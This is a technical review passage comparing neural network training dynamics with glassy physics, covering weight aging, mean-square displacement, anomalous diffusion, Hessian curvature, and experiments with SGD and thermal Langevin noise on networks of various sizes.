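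Ghorbani and colleagues changed the Hessian's spectrum, rather than the updates, by altering batch normalisation. Batch normalisation usually computes its means and variances from each batch, which keeps the largest eigenvalues close to the others. When the researchers computed these from the full dataset, large outliers returned and training became much slower, although the largest eigenvalue stayed about the same. The slowdown therefore seems to depend more on how far the largest eigenvalues are from the rest than on the size of the largest one.

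A result in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) appears to contradict this explanation. The paper also restricts training to a "bulk" of directions, but training makes no progress unless the bulk has about 4,000 dimensions. However, the paper defines the bulk by how a small change in the initial weights affects the final weights, and includes directions in which training leaves that change almost unaltered. These directions probably have almost no influence on the loss. The loss can fall only along directions that still have some slope, so "flat" in the explanation has to mean weakly curved.

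### Large language models

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, studied saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. At each checkpoint they searched for the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. Two divided by this rate measures the curvature along the update. This curvature fell rapidly early in training and then rose for the rest of the run, which covered about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

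The landscape along the updates thus became steeper as training continued. Kalra and colleagues expected this because the learning rate was falling, and smaller steps remain stable where the landscape is steeper. This link may not always hold, since Ghorbani and colleagues saw the large eigenvalues of a residual network shrink after a cut in the learning rate. The landscape can also be steep along the updates and still be flat in many other directions.

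Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights on a set of Wikipedia articles. They found very large negative eigenvalues, so the loss on this text could still fall steeply. They call the result only indicative because they do not know what data OpenAI used for training. They also measured the spectrum at only one point in training, so the result cannot show how the curvature changed.

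Neither study compares a model's weights at two times, so neither tests for aging. The public OLMo-2 checkpoints allow such a comparison, but it would have to correct for the model's falling learning rate.

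## How does training differ from a glass once the loss is near zero?

Once the training loss is close to zero, the networks of the 2018 experiment stop aging, apart from a slowdown that weaker noise explains. A quenched 3-spin model keeps aging even when its energy has almost stopped changing. *Comparing Dynamics* reports this difference and several others for the period after $t_2$, the time at which the loss gets close to zero:

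| | Networks after $t_2$ | 3-spin model after a quench |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or energy | Approaches its lowest possible value | Levels off near the threshold |
| Aging | Stops, after a correction for changing noise | Continues |
| Plateau in the MSD | None | Present, and longer in an older system |
| Growth of the MSD | Roughly proportional to $t$ at moderate $t$ | Slow escape from the plateau, towards a limit of 2 |

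The 2018 team concludes that batch noise makes the weights diffuse at or near the bottom of the landscape, not necessarily at the same rate in every direction. Bonnaire and colleagues, in their notes on lectures by team member Giulio Biroli, describe this motion as diffusion over the set of weights with zero or very small loss. Later measurements support the idea that the weights keep wandering, but several are inconsistent with ordinary diffusion.

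### How close to zero?

A training loss cannot fall below zero, so the loss curve shows how far a network is from the best possible value. But the loss must be very close to zero to rule out a stall like the glass's, because gradient descent in the 3-spin model ends only about 1.5% short of the lowest energy. A network that initially gives ten classes equal probability starts with a negative log-likelihood of about 2.3, and 1.5% of that is 0.035. If its loss stalled there, the network would still give the correct class a typical probability of about 97%. Perfect accuracy on the training images therefore doesn't rule out such a stall. Better evidence against one is that the loss continues to fall towards zero after $t_2$, though much more slowly than before.

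The weights can diffuse only because the loss has not reached exactly zero. If a network fits every example perfectly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so every batch gives a zero gradient and SGD stops.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives how the noise fades in networks without nonlinear units. Such a network learns the features of its task one after another, strongest first. The noise along a feature peaks before the network has fully learned it, then decays to zero. If the labels contain random errors, the noise persists and the weights keep fluctuating. The derivation assumes a particular balance between the layers, but experiments without that balance gave qualitatively the same result.

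The two-weight toy network behaves this way if its inputs vary at random and the correct answer always equals the input. With equal weights and $p=w_1w_2$, the variance of the noise on each weight is proportional to $p(1-p)^2$. It is largest at $p=1/3$, where the network's output is a third of the correct answer, and it vanishes at $p=1$.

Corlouer and colleagues draw new label errors at every update, so no network can memorise them. An overparameterised network can memorise the fixed labels of a finite dataset, including the wrong ones, and its training noise can then fade. In the 2018 experiment, the losses whose formulas are known approach zero without reaching it, so a little noise remains throughout the run.

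### What stops when aging stops

The networks' weights keep slowing down after $t_2$. If the noise strength $D$ falls tenfold, diffusing weights need ten times as long to travel the same distance, and the uncorrected MSD curves look like those of an aging system. In the 2018 results, the curves for different waiting times coincide once each is divided by $D(t_w)$, so the weaker noise accounts for the remaining slowdown, which is what "interrupted aging" means here. In a glass at a fixed temperature, the noise does not weaken, so the slowdown has to come from the landscape.

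The division doesn't automatically make the curves coincide, since they stay apart before $t_2$. But the comparison with that earlier period is not entirely fair. If the noise in real networks rises and falls as each feature is learned, as it does in linear networks, it changes fastest during the descent, when the correction is least accurate.

Coinciding curves also do not exclude a smooth drift. Suppose the weights move in a fixed direction as $c\ln t$, as they do for a linear classifier on separable data, while $D$ falls as $k/t^2$. For $t$ much shorter than $t_w$, the corrected MSD is

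$$\frac{\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)}{D(t_w)}\approx\frac{c^2\,(t/t_w)^2}{k/t_w^2}=\frac{c^2}{k}\,t^2$$

Under steady drift, the mean-square displacement depends only on the elapsed time $t$, so curves for different waiting times coincide even without diffusion. Drift would give a slope of 2 on a log-log plot, but the networks' curves have a slope of about 1 at moderate $t$, which makes noise the likelier cause of the late motion. The evidence for diffusion therefore requires both the coincidence of the curves and their slope.

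### The weak points of the 2018 result

The evidence is weakest for ResNet-18, the deepest and most realistic of the four networks. The team could not follow its training long enough after $t_2$, and its late curves mix aging and stationary motion. A version of LeNet, another small convolutional network, reached 77% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, and its curves coincided at least as well as those of the small convolutional network among the four.

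For deeper, wider and more accurate residual networks, the curves had the slope expected of diffusion, but after the noise correction they overlapped less closely than ResNet-18's. The correction may be the cause, as the team suspected, but it is still unclear whether aging ends in the networks most like those used in practice.

The same problem limits what the slope can show. According to *Comparing Dynamics*, the MSD grows in proportion to $t$ only while $t$ is not too large, because $D$ changes during the measurement. A bend in the curve could therefore come from fading noise or from motion that was never ordinary diffusion.

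### A slope below 1

Diffusion is anomalous if the MSD grows not in proportion to $t$ but as

$$\Delta\propto t^{c},\qquad c\neq 1$$

The motion is called subdiffusion if $c$ is below 1 and superdiffusion if it is above 1. With $c=0.78$, a thousandfold increase in time multiplies the MSD by about 219.

This is the late exponent in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*. The team used plain SGD to train residual networks with 14 to 110 layers, and the same networks without skip connections. In the main example, a 14-layer network learned CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, or 24,000 updates, with batches of 1,024 images and a learning rate of 0.1. The MSD from a single starting time was too noisy, so the team averaged it over all starting times in a window of 1,000 updates.

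In the early windows, the slope was below 1 at short times and above 1 at longer ones. After about 21,000 updates, a single slope of 0.78 fitted the whole window. The motion remained subdiffusive when the team extended training to 5,000 epochs. Networks with learning rates below 0.05 did not reach this stage within 500 epochs, and at a rate of 0.001 the early slope was 2, the value for steady drift.

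Fading noise is an unlikely explanation. If $D$ falls as the inverse square of time, the slope of the MSD curve for diffusing weights is

$$\frac{t_w}{t_w+t}$$

At $t_w=21{,}000$ and $t=1{,}000$ this is still 0.95. The noise would have to fade much faster to lower the slope to 0.78 in such a short window.

How SGD draws its batches may matter more. An epoch here is 48 updates, so a window covers about 20 epochs. If the network sees each image once per epoch, the cancellation of batch noise that Kühn and Rosenow describe would lower the slope on any landscape.

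### Is the landscape a fractal?

The paper instead proposes that the landscape is fractal in the regions that SGD crosses early in training, with bumps on bumps over a wide range of sizes. Steep stretches of this landscape occasionally produce very large gradients, which carry the weights over long distances and out of local minima. Later the weights reach a flatter region and move subdiffusively.

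To test this, the team compared the losses at pairs of points along the training path. On a fractal landscape, the average squared difference in loss grows as a power of the distance between the points, with an exponent between 0 and 2. The exponent was 1.8 early in training, over distances from 0.4 to 10, but late in training the squared difference hardly depended on distance.

An exponent of 1.8 is weak evidence that the loss landscape is fractal, because a smooth slope gives 2. On a smooth slope, the difference in loss is proportional to the distance, so the squared difference grows as the distance squared. The points also come from the path of SGD, which tends to go downhill, so they don't sample the landscape evenly.

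The distribution of the gradients is better evidence that something unusual happens early on. Its tails were far heavier than a Gaussian's in the first 1,000 updates and less heavy in the last 1,000. The team also simulated a walker with Gaussian noise on an artificial two-dimensional fractal surface. The walker was superdiffusive until it entered its final minimum, after about 139 steps, and subdiffusive afterward. On a smooth bowl its exponent was close to 2, which the team takes as evidence against smooth landscapes. But a two-dimensional bowl has only two curvatures, while the curvatures of a network's loss can span many powers of ten. The team notes that its fractal surface is not derived from a network, which limits how far the mechanism applies to real training.

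Even if the early landscape is fractal, the late exponent needs a separate explanation. The paper attributes the late subdiffusion to a flatter landscape with smaller fluctuations in the gradient. Smaller fluctuations alone would lower the MSD curve but leave its slope at 1. For the slope to fall below 1, later steps must also partly cancel earlier ones, or steps must become rarer over time.

### Subdiffusion in a smooth bowl

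Kunin and colleagues obtain anomalous diffusion from an ordinary quadratic bowl. If $\delta_i$ is the change in all the weights at update $i$, and the statistics of these changes no longer depend on time, the squared distance travelled in $t$ updates averages

$$t\,\langle|\delta|^2\rangle+2\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}(t-k)\,\langle\delta_i\cdot\delta_{i+k}\rangle$$

The first term is ordinary diffusion. The second is positive if steps tend to repeat earlier ones and negative if they tend to reverse them.

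Momentum gives the weights inertia, so along each direction of the bowl they behave like a mass on a spring, shaken by noise. In steep directions they overshoot and swing back, which slows their spread, while in flatter directions they keep moving the same way for longer, which speeds it up. For the experiment's default settings, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a momentum of 0.9, the theory predicts that the boundary between these two behaviors is at a curvature of about 26. A learning rate ten times larger lowers the boundary to 2.6, so more directions oscillate and the weights can spread more slowly.

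Kunin and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-18 whose performance had already converged. From a single measurement, they predicted the average squared length of a step for a range of learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. The predictions matched, which suggests that the network stayed in the same bowl throughout. For the exponent, the theory gives only trends, not a formula. The exponent also depended on the batch size, although the batch size does not affect whether a direction oscillates. And the network was classifying ImageNet, where a ResNet-18's loss levels off well above zero.

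Momentum cannot explain the exponent of 0.78, since those networks trained without it. But a bowl also pulls the weights back when there is no momentum. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, studied plain SGD near a point where the average gradient is zero. They assumed, as Kunin and colleagues did, that the noise is stronger in steeper directions, in proportion to the curvature. For a small learning rate $\alpha$, the variance along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ is then roughly

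$$V(t)=\frac{\alpha\gamma}{2}\left(1-e^{-2\alpha\lambda t}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the ratio of noise to curvature. In steep directions the variance soon stops growing, at a level that doesn't depend on the curvature. In nearly flat directions it grows in proportion to $t$ for as long as anyone is likely to train. What counts as flat depends on the length of the run. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.001, the variance levels off only after about 50,000 updates.

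A mixture of such directions can give a slope between 0 and 1. Suppose there are six times as many directions for every tenfold drop in curvature. Each tenfold increase in time then lets six times as many directions reach their limit, and the MSD grows as $t^{0.78}$, because $10^{0.78}\approx 6$. The factor of six is chosen only to reproduce the measured exponent, but the example works without a fractal surface, barriers or momentum. The MSD also has no plateau, because some directions are still spreading when others have stopped.

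Ignashin and colleagues tested their formula on small language models. In the smallest one, trained on Shakespeare, they could compute the full Hessian, and the pattern of spreading and confined directions agreed with the theory up to an overall constant. For a model with 6.6 million weights, they started 50 independent SGD runs from the same point and followed the 20 steepest directions. The variance levelled off at about the same value in all 20 directions, and this value was proportional to the learning rate.

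The larger test therefore confirms that the weights are confined in steep directions, but it gives little evidence about the flat ones, where the weights should wander most. The theory also assumes that SGD draws each batch independently, so it leaves out the cancellation of noise within an epoch.

### Diffusion through a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compare late training to a liquid seeping through porous rock, where dead ends and narrow passages slow the spread. The pores correspond to regions of low loss. Their measurements include language models that kept training on the same data after converging.

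They fitted a power law to the distance travelled instead of its square, so their exponents must be doubled for comparison with the mean squared displacement (MSD), for which ordinary diffusion has an exponent of 1. The doubled exponents are 0.66 and 0.64 for two language models with 1 million and 15 million weights, and 0.98, close to ordinary diffusion, for one with 33 million. For three image classifiers they are below 0.01. ResNet-18 has an exponent of 0.008, so its squared distance grows by only 6% when time increases a thousandfold.

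The image classifiers had hardly moved any further. They were trained first with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and then with SGD at a low learning rate, so a large early displacement could have dominated the total distance and hidden a small later growth.

The good fits are better evidence for a power law than for the porous-medium theory. The theory expresses the exponent as a ratio of two numbers, one for how quickly the volume of low-loss weights grows and one for how freely SGD moves through it. Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated the first number separately but calculated the second from the measured exponent, so the ratio had to match the data. They also checked a predicted inequality between the two numbers, but in terms of the exponent it only requires that the motion not be superdiffusive.

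### If the diffusion is anomalous

The loss approaches zero regardless of how the weights move, so this difference from the 3-spin model remains whatever the exponent. The absence of a plateau also still holds for the four networks in the 2018 study, since a curve with a slope of 0.78 keeps rising. However, the image classifiers whose weights barely move show that a plateau need not be absent for every way of training and measuring.

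Whether aging really stops depends on the cause of the subdiffusion. In a bowl whose directions have settled, the MSD depends only on $t$. A walker that gets held up in traps behaves differently. If the time it spends in a trap varies enormously, an older walker is more likely to be sitting in a trap that holds it for very long. Its MSD is proportional to

$$(t_w+t)^c-t_w^c$$

The fractional diffusion equation that Hennick and De Baerdemacker use gives this result where the loss is flat. For $c=0.78$ and $t=1{,}000$, the two kinds of subdiffusion compare as follows, in units that give both the same MSD at $t_w=0$:

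| Waiting time | MSD with traps | MSD in a settled bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 157 | 219 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 219 |
| 1,000,000 | 37 | 219 |

Traps would thus bring back the aging that the 2018 study found to have stopped. The study's curves coincide, which favours the bowl, but a factor of 1.5 is easy to miss on a logarithmic plot, and the correction for noise could hide it. The right correction also depends on the cause. In a fixed bowl, multiplying all the noise by a constant multiplies every displacement by the same constant, so dividing the MSD by $D$ is right for any exponent $c$. If weaker noise instead slows the motion without otherwise changing it, the right divisor is $D^c$. For a tenfold change in $D$ and $c = 0.78$, the two corrections differ by a factor of about 1.7.

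The most doubtful claim is that the weights diffuse freely. In the bowl picture, they do so only along directions too flat to confine them during the run, and in the trap picture they are repeatedly held up. The traps could also be valleys behind barriers, so a slope below 1 reopens the question of whether late training crosses barriers. The successful step-length predictions for ResNet-18 count against such crossings, but they cover only one network, which had not fitted its data. A more direct test would follow a fully fitted network at widely spaced waiting times, draw its batches independently, and measure the MSD separately along steep and flat directions.

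## Do the findings hold when the noise is thermal?

Overparameterised networks still diffuse without aging or a plateau when the noise is thermal, as *Comparing Dynamics* found under SGD once the loss was near zero. Kerr Winter and Janssen tested this by giving networks Langevin noise at a known, constant temperature. Networks with weight decay, or with too few weights to fit their data, do age at low temperature, but they show no plateau from caging either. Some measurements that look glassy have simpler explanations.

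### How thermal noise differs from SGD noise

Thermal noise pushes every weight equally hard at every point of the landscape. In equilibrium, the probability of a set of weights $w$ is then proportional to $e^{-L(w)/T}$, so the temperature alone determines how often the loss is high. This isn't true of SGD noise, which Huang and Deng explain can keep the weights circulating in a preferred direction even after the loss has levelled off. Such circulation can't happen in equilibrium.

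The difference between SGD noise and thermal noise matters most at the bottom of the loss landscape. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) shows by derivation that part of SGD noise is proportional to the training loss, so the noise fades as the loss approaches zero. Thermal noise keeps moving the weights even across a region of zero loss, and the mean squared displacement (MSD) needs no correction for changing noise.

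Barrier crossing also differs between thermal noise and SGD. Under thermal noise, climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 takes about as long as climbing from 1.01 to 1.02, because only the height of the barrier matters. Huang and Deng review a theoretical result for SGD with squared error in which the change in the logarithm of the loss matters instead. The first climb doubles the loss and the second raises it by about 1%, so the first is much harder for SGD.

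One can still define an effective temperature for SGD in some cases. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) obtains one from the relation between fluctuations and response when the final training loss is above zero. When that loss is zero, it measures the noise by how far apart two copies of a network end up if they start from the same weights. But even with noise of the right strength, Langevin dynamics differs from SGD because SGD takes steps of finite size. Ignashin and colleagues give a one-weight example in which the curvature varies from batch to batch. For some learning rates, the Langevin equation predicts that the weight's variance settles, while under SGD it grows exponentially. An experiment with thermal noise is therefore better evidence about the landscape than about ordinary training.

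### The networks and their noise

The networks have ten inputs, six hidden layers of equal width and one output, with ReLU units. The hidden layers are 30 to 82 units wide, which gives each network between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The main task is to tell even digits from odd ones in the 60,000 MNIST training images. Kerr Winter and Janssen reduced each image to ten numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of pixels that vary most. They repeated much of the work on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes split into two groups of five. The study used about 10,000 networks, many of which needed over 100 hours of processor time each.

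The loss is a quadratic hinge loss plus weight decay of strength $\lambda$:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f_w(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$$

The labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1. Like the ordinary hinge loss, the first term can be exactly zero throughout a region of weight space.

The weights follow

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=-\mu\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}+\xi_i(t),\qquad \langle\xi_i(t)\,\xi_j(t')\rangle=\frac{2\mu T}{n}\,\delta_{ij}\,\delta(t-t')$$

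with a learning rate $\mu$ of 0.001. Because of the factor $1/n$, the energy in this convention is $nL$, the loss summed over all the examples. In the smallest MNIST network, the energy per weight is about 6 when every output is zero and about 0.1 after training without weight decay. The experiment used temperatures from 1 down to 0, so it covered both sides of that final value.

Because Langevin training is slow, Kerr Winter and Janssen first trained each network with SGD to reach a low-loss region. They then switched to Langevin dynamics and, in most runs, waited 20,000 steps before measuring. They averaged the results over about 50 random starts, leaving out networks whose weights grew without limit.

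### Two transitions

Before measuring any motion, Kerr Winter and Janssen mapped the loss landscape by training networks of many sizes with many strengths of weight decay. Without weight decay, the final loss drops from about $10^{-2}$ in small networks to about $10^{-10}$ in large ones. Zero loss becomes reachable at about 0.18 weights per example, which for MNIST means 10,800 weights, or a width of about 45. This is well below one weight per example, probably because the digits follow regularities and the hinge loss is zero once outputs pass a margin. Some larger networks still failed to reach zero from some starting points. Kerr Winter and Janssen compare this transition to jamming, in which particles become too crowded to avoid overlapping.

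The second transition depends on weight decay. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.03, all the weights shrink to zero and the loss is 0.5. Below that, training finds solutions with nonzero weights and losses around 0.1. The researchers checked this by training ten networks on each side of the threshold. At $\lambda=0.04$ all ten ended at the same point, while at $\lambda=0.01$ they ended at different points with different losses. The different losses are better evidence for many minima than the different points, because swapping two hidden units changes the point without changing the function.

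Zero weights remain a local minimum for any positive $\lambda$, even below the transition. The network's output is a sum of products of seven weights, one from each layer, so when the weights are near zero, the output is tiny compared with the quadratic penalty. Training begins to find other minima at the transition. The minimum at zero may be why a few runs near the transition stayed at a high loss for a long time.

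With strong weight decay, the weights settle at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss landscape, so Kerr Winter and Janssen measured the dynamics in the other three phases. The regularised networks have width 30 and weight decay $\lambda=0.01$. The other two kinds have no weight decay. The underparameterised networks also have width 30, and the overparameterised ones have width 72 (about 26,700 weights).

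### Counting the weights that have moved

Their main measure is the overlap function, the fraction of weights that lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of where they were at $t_w$:

$$Q(t,t_w)=\left\langle\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Theta\big(\epsilon-|w_i(t_w+t)-w_i(t_w)|\big)\right\rangle$$

The step function $\Theta$ is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 if it is negative. If four weights change by 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 0, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the overlap is 0.75. A single weight that moves far can dominate the MSD but not the overlap.

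In a glass made of particles, researchers can base $\epsilon$ on the particle diameter. Weights have no comparable length, so Kerr Winter and Janssen set $\epsilon$ to a small fraction of the weights' standard deviation: 1/300 in the regularised phase, 1/500 in the underparameterised one and 1/6,000 in the overparameterised one. Their relaxation time, $\tau_{90}$, is the time $Q$ takes to fall to 0.9, when a tenth of the weights have moved by a fraction of a percent of that standard deviation. Because $\epsilon$ differs between phases, values of $\tau_{90}$ are not comparable between them. The pattern within each phase seems robust. Changing $\epsilon$ by a factor of 50 shifted the curve of $\tau_{90}$ against temperature without altering its shape, and waiting for $Q$ to fall to $1/e$ gave similar results.

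| Test | Regularised | Underparameterised | Overparameterised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation time, high temperature | Proportional to $1/T$ | Proportional to $1/T$ | Proportional to $1/T$ |
| Relaxation time, low temperature | Levels off | Levels off | Proportional to $1/T$ |
| MSD, low temperature | Follows the curve for $T=0$ | Follows the curve for $T=0$ | Ordinary diffusion |
| Plateau caused by caging | None | None | None |
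| Separate slow and fast weights, low temperature | Yes | Yes | On MNIST only |
| Aging | At low temperature | At low temperature, weaker | None |

### Relaxation times and two power laws

The relaxation time of a glass rises steeply on cooling, and in idealised theories it becomes infinite at a temperature above zero. None of the networks behaved like this. At high temperature, their relaxation time was the one expected of freely diffusing weights, for which

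$$Q(t)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{4Dt}}\right),\qquad D=\frac{\mu T}{n}$$

The error function, erf, gives the fraction of a Gaussian distribution within a given distance of its mean. Temperature and time appear only as the product $Tt$, so halving the temperature doubles the relaxation time.

At low temperature, the relaxation time in the regularised and underparameterised networks levels off at its $T=0$ value. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the weights are by then trapped in basins. If so, the weights must still be moving down the sides of those basins, since without noise only a gradient can move them. The overparameterised networks have no gradient at zero loss. Their relaxation time becomes infinite only at $T=0$, when there is no noise to move the weights either.

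When time is measured in units of $\tau_{90}$, the overlap curves for different temperatures fall on one common curve, which decays as $t^{-0.48}$ in the regularised phase. Kerr Winter and Janssen count this as agreement with mode-coupling theory, a theory of structural glasses, which are glasses made of densely packed particles. The simplest version of the theory has an exponent of −0.5. But so does free diffusion, since at long times the formula above becomes

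$$Q(t)\approx\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\pi D t}}$$

Under free diffusion, the weights spread in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, while the window around each starting weight has a fixed width. Free diffusion also puts all the curves on top of one another, because only the product $Tt$ matters. Neither result is therefore evidence of a glass at high temperature. The low-temperature curves lie on the same common curve, but the slopes drive the motion there, so free diffusion can't be the whole explanation.

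Kerr Winter and Janssen did find and reject a second false match. In the regularised phase, each overlap curve eventually leaves the common curve and begins to level off, and its final value falls with temperature as $T^{-0.48}$. Mode-coupling theory again offers an exponent of −0.5. However, in the quadratic well that weight decay creates, each weight has an equilibrium variance of $T/(\lambda n)$. The chance of finding a weight within $\epsilon$ of a starting point near the centre is then approximately

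$$Q_\infty\approx 2\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda n}{2\pi T}}$$

which falls as $T^{-0.5}$. With the networks' measured starting weights and $\epsilon$, the full formula for the well gave values similar to the observed ones. The power law is therefore a result of weight decay, not a sign of glassy behaviour.

### Displacements and aging

At high temperature the MSD has a slope of 1 in all three phases, although weight decay bends the regularised curves at long times. In the overparameterised phase the slope is 1 at every positive temperature. At $T=0$ these networks hardly move, with an MSD of about $10^{-16}$ after 100,000 steps.

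At low temperature, the regularised and underparameterised curves show a small plateau at short times, like that of a caged particle. Kerr Winter and Janssen attribute it to the slopes of the landscape because it also appears at $T=0$, where there is no thermal rattling. This test is weaker than it looks in a cold network that is still descending, because a thermal plateau shrinks with the temperature but the downhill drift does not, so the drift could hide the plateau. One could largely remove the drift by starting two copies from the same weights with different noise and measuring the distance between them. The overparameterised result is more convincing because those networks have no drift to hide a plateau.

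The displacements of individual weights are not always Gaussian. The researchers measured this with

$$\alpha_2=\frac{\langle\Delta w^4\rangle}{3\langle\Delta w^2\rangle^2}-1$$

which is 0 for a Gaussian distribution, and 1 if half the weights stay put while the displacements of the other half are Gaussian. In hot networks it departs from zero only at long times, and in cold ones at all times. Histograms of the displacements at low temperature have two peaks, one for slow weights and one for fast weights. In structural glasses a similar split develops because neighbouring particles move together, but weights have no neighbours in that sense. One possible source is units that are off for every image, because the data then exert no force on their weights. The overparameterised networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the split, so it is not a general property of that phase.

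Aging appeared only where the slopes dominated the noise. The relaxation time grew with the waiting time in regularised networks at a temperature of $10^{-6}$, and less strongly in underparameterised ones at $10^{-4}$. The waiting times ran from 20,000 to 150,000 steps, too narrow a range to establish a law for this growth. A slowing descent on a smooth landscape could also produce this aging. The overparameterised networks did not age at any temperature. This supports the interpretation that aging ended in the 2018 results because the weights had reached a nearly flat region.

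### Why is there no plateau?

Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the basins of a network's landscape have no typical size. In a structural glass, by contrast, the cages are about one particle diameter across and the barriers around them have a typical height. A network's basins may be much longer in some directions than in others and have no typical escape time.

A plain quadratic bowl can hide its plateaus in this way under thermal noise, as it can under SGD. Take the earlier bowl with six curvatures from 1 down to 0.00001, now under Langevin dynamics in equilibrium with $\mu=1$ and noise of variance $2T$ per unit of time. In each direction the MSD levels off at $2T/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the curvature, but the average over all six does not:

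| Time | Average MSD, in units of $T$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 123 |
| 1,000 | 897 |
| 10,000 | 5,650 |

By time 1,000 the three steepest directions have stopped spreading, yet the average still grows more than sixfold between times 1,000 and 10,000. Thermal noise makes the weights wander furthest along the flattest directions, so these dominate the average. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) distinguishes landscapes with a few separate scales from landscapes with a continuous range, and argues that very large datasets lead to a nearly continuous one. A few widely separated scales could produce visible steps in the MSD, which a continuous range would smooth out.

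A direct test would measure the MSD along each eigenvector of the Hessian. In a bowl, every curve would level off permanently at a height inversely proportional to the curvature. Behind a barrier, a curve would level off and later rise again. If cages vary widely in size, these plateaus would appear at very different heights and times. Another test would repeatedly copy a noisy network, cool the copy to $T=0$ and check whether it reaches the same minimum as before. If basins have a typical size, the distances at which the minimum changes should cluster around one value. This test would suit the regularised and underparameterised networks best, because on a flat floor almost every copy would stop at a new point.

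In a related test, Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, measured how often two nearby sets of starting weights led to different outcomes, and fitted this fraction with a power of the distance between them. In their main example, an image classifier trained on MNIST with half the labels corrupted, the exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude in distance. Bringing the starts closer together hardly made the same outcome more likely, so the test detected no smallest basin size. But the networks trained with SGD and momentum, and "outcome" meant which units in the last hidden layer had vanished. Basins around a trained network under thermal noise may look different.

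Some evidence points the other way. In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) applied Langevin noise at various temperatures $T$ to a network with about 900 weights, trained on 300 random examples. The correlation time of the loss fluctuations was proportional to $1/T$. Since the diffusion rate is proportional to $T$, the distance the weights would diffuse in one correlation time was the same at every temperature. When they let the weights diffuse without any gradient, the loss stayed low up to about this distance and then rose by orders of magnitude.

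This landscape therefore has a typical length, but the MSD need not plateau, because only about 20 to 60 directions were confined and the free ones would dominate the average. Jules and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood, which rises exponentially as an example approaches the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a hotter network reaches steeper parts of the walls in the confined directions. The result may not carry over to the quadratic hinge loss, whose walls rise quadratically.

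Averaging over layers could also hide cages. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (Huang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose middle layers relax quickly while the layers near the input and output remain slow and out of equilibrium. In this model, unlike an ordinary network, the states of the units can move as well as the weights. If the networks of width 30 had the same structure, the average would barely show it, because their first and last layers together contain only 7% of the weights.

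Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, report both a plateau and aging in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned an arithmetic task by grokking, memorising the training examples long before it could solve new ones. They split the network into copies, added weak Gaussian noise and tracked the correlation between the copies' weights. When the copies separated at the start of training, the correlation fell, levelled off during memorisation and fell again around the time the network began to generalise. Copies that separated later stayed nearly identical for much longer.

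But the comparison with a cage is doubtful, because the weights moved along an almost straight path during memorisation. This looks more like slow drift down a smooth channel than back-and-forth motion in a confined space. The team also used adaptive optimisers, which rescale the gradient for each weight, so the added noise does not define a temperature.

### How far the results reach

The thermal experiment mainly compares networks with structural glasses, not with mean-field spin glasses. The two kinds of glass are related because the simplified equations of mode-coupling theory have the same form as the equilibrium equations of spherical $p$-spin models. The version of these equations with the $t^{-0.5}$ decay corresponds to $p=2$, whose landscape has only two minima, so even a genuine match with that exponent would not have shown that the networks' landscape is rough.

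The networks are small and fully connected, and each image consists of only ten numbers. The experiment also trained the networks with SGD first, so it never followed a thermal quench from random weights. SGD may have led the networks to regions that Langevin dynamics would have reached much later or not at all.

Kerr Winter and Janssen did not vary the network and dataset sizes together at a fixed ratio, because the computation would have taken too long. Measurements at a single size cannot detect barriers that grow with the system, as those of the 3-spin model do. If the relaxation time at a fixed low temperature rose steeply as both sizes increased, that would be evidence of barriers that these networks are too small to reveal.

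## Does a network too small for its data behave like a glass?

Networks too small to fit their data show aging in every study discussed here, and it lasts as long as anyone has followed it. This makes them the best candidates for glassy behaviour in deep learning. It is less clear whether their weights are trapped, as a glass is, or whether the aging comes from a rough loss landscape.

### Ten hidden units

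*Comparing Dynamics* reports a control experiment that cut the wide network's hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10 and kept the same CIFAR-10 images, batch size and learning rate. The smaller network had about 31,000 weights to fit 50,000 images, each with ten target outputs. Its training loss levelled off above zero. The MSD curves for different waiting times coincided at short times, as they nearly do in the 3-spin model, and then separated, with slower movement after longer waiting times.

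The team thought the coincidence at short times might mean that the weights were trapped around bad local minima. They conjectured a phase transition between two regimes. In the easy phase, networks have enough weights to fit the data, bad minima don't affect the dynamics, and flat directions govern the motion. In the hard phase, networks have too few weights, the landscape is rough, and the dynamics are glassy. They suggested that extra weights stretch a rough landscape and make it easier to explore, much as adding continuous variables to a simulated glass greatly speeds up its relaxation. Bonnaire and colleagues also compare the small network to a glass that ends up in bad minima, but say the theory of these transitions is incomplete.

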